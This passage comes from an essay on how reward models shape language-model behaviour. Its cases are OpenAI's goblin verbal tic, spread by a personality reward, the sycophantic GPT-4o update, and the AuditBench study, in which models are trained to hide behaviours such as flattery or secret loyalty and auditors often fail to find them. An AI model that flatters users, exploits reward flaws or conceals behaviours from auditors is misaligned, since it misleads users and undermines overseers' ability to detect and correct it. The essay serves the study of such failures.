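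The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response.

OpenAI then compared answers that the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, checking whether those that mentioned goblins or gremlins scored higher than those that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

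This comparison identified the source, but it doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the reward. The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, and answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again would have shown whether the word itself raised the score. OpenAI doesn't mention doing this or say how large the score differences were. It also doesn't say whether the reward came from a scalar model, a written rubric or something else, so outsiders can't tell which kind of reward model failed.

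OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The policy uses the same network weights for every personality, so a habit it learned in one could appear in the others. Separate scores and editable features are meant to prevent different failures from this one.

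Later training probably spread the habit further. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI resorted to a written instruction for Codex, its programming tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

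### Testing the policy instead

Someone could accept all this and still argue that developers don't need to understand reward models. Users deal only with the policy. A flaw in the reward harms nobody if the policy never exploits it, as with the agent in the grid game that learned to reach its goal from a faulty reward. A reward that people understand perfectly can still train a bad policy, so developers have to test the policy anyway. Overoptimisation strengthens this argument, because the reward keeps rising after quality has peaked, and developers can find out when to stop only by testing the answers separately. On this view, they should put their effort into better tests and leave the reward model opaque.

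Before launching the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and safety checks, had experts talk to the model, and gave the update to a small number of users. The automated evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive results.

Better testing, or more attention to the existing tests, might have been enough to stop OpenAI from launching the sycophantic model. The company had no launch test for sycophancy and overruled the testers who noticed a problem. It has since promised to add such a test and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

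But the trial with users had a weakness that more users wouldn't have fixed. One of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the new reward had also trained the model to get thumbs-ups. A policy that exploits a bias in the reward will also score well on any test that shares the bias. To choose independent tests, developers need some idea of which qualities the reward scores highly.

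In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often testing uncovers a behaviour when the tester doesn't know what to look for. They trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit to it. An automated investigator questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. When the investigator could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. This rose to 58.0% with the most successful tool, which used another language model to write varied openings for the tested model to continue.

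These results partly support testing from the outside, since tools that read the models' internal activity did worse than the best outside methods, and sparse autoencoders hardly helped. But even the best method missed the behaviour in 42% of attempts, even with ten guesses. Which test worked best also depended on the behaviour. The chatting investigator recognised excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64 attempts, but in 41 when it could read summaries of conversations generated by a separate testing program. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the same summaries reduced its successes from 60 to 37.

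The models in *AuditBench* learned their behaviours from example conversations and invented documents, so there was no reward to examine, and the study can't show whether examining one would have worked better than testing the policy. Its models were also trained to hide their behaviour, whereas GPT-5.1 mentioned goblins openly.

People noticed the goblins by watching the policy, and OpenAI learned where to look by sorting the responses by personality. But those observations couldn't identify which reward was responsible. OpenAI found the cause by comparing the scores, and could then remove that reward. Otherwise, it would have had to retrain models with different rewards removed, or keep adding instructions like the one for Codex.

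OpenAI made the comparison only after it had launched GPT-5.4 and started training GPT-5.5. In principle, it could have done so while training GPT-5.1, because the comparison needed only the model's answers and their scores, which reinforcement learning produces anyway. But nobody had a reason to check the word "goblin". An automatic search could compare scores for every word, but a reward for playful language would presumably favour hundreds of words, most of them harmless. Someone would still have had to identify "goblin" as a problem, and OpenAI thought a single "little goblin" could even be charming.
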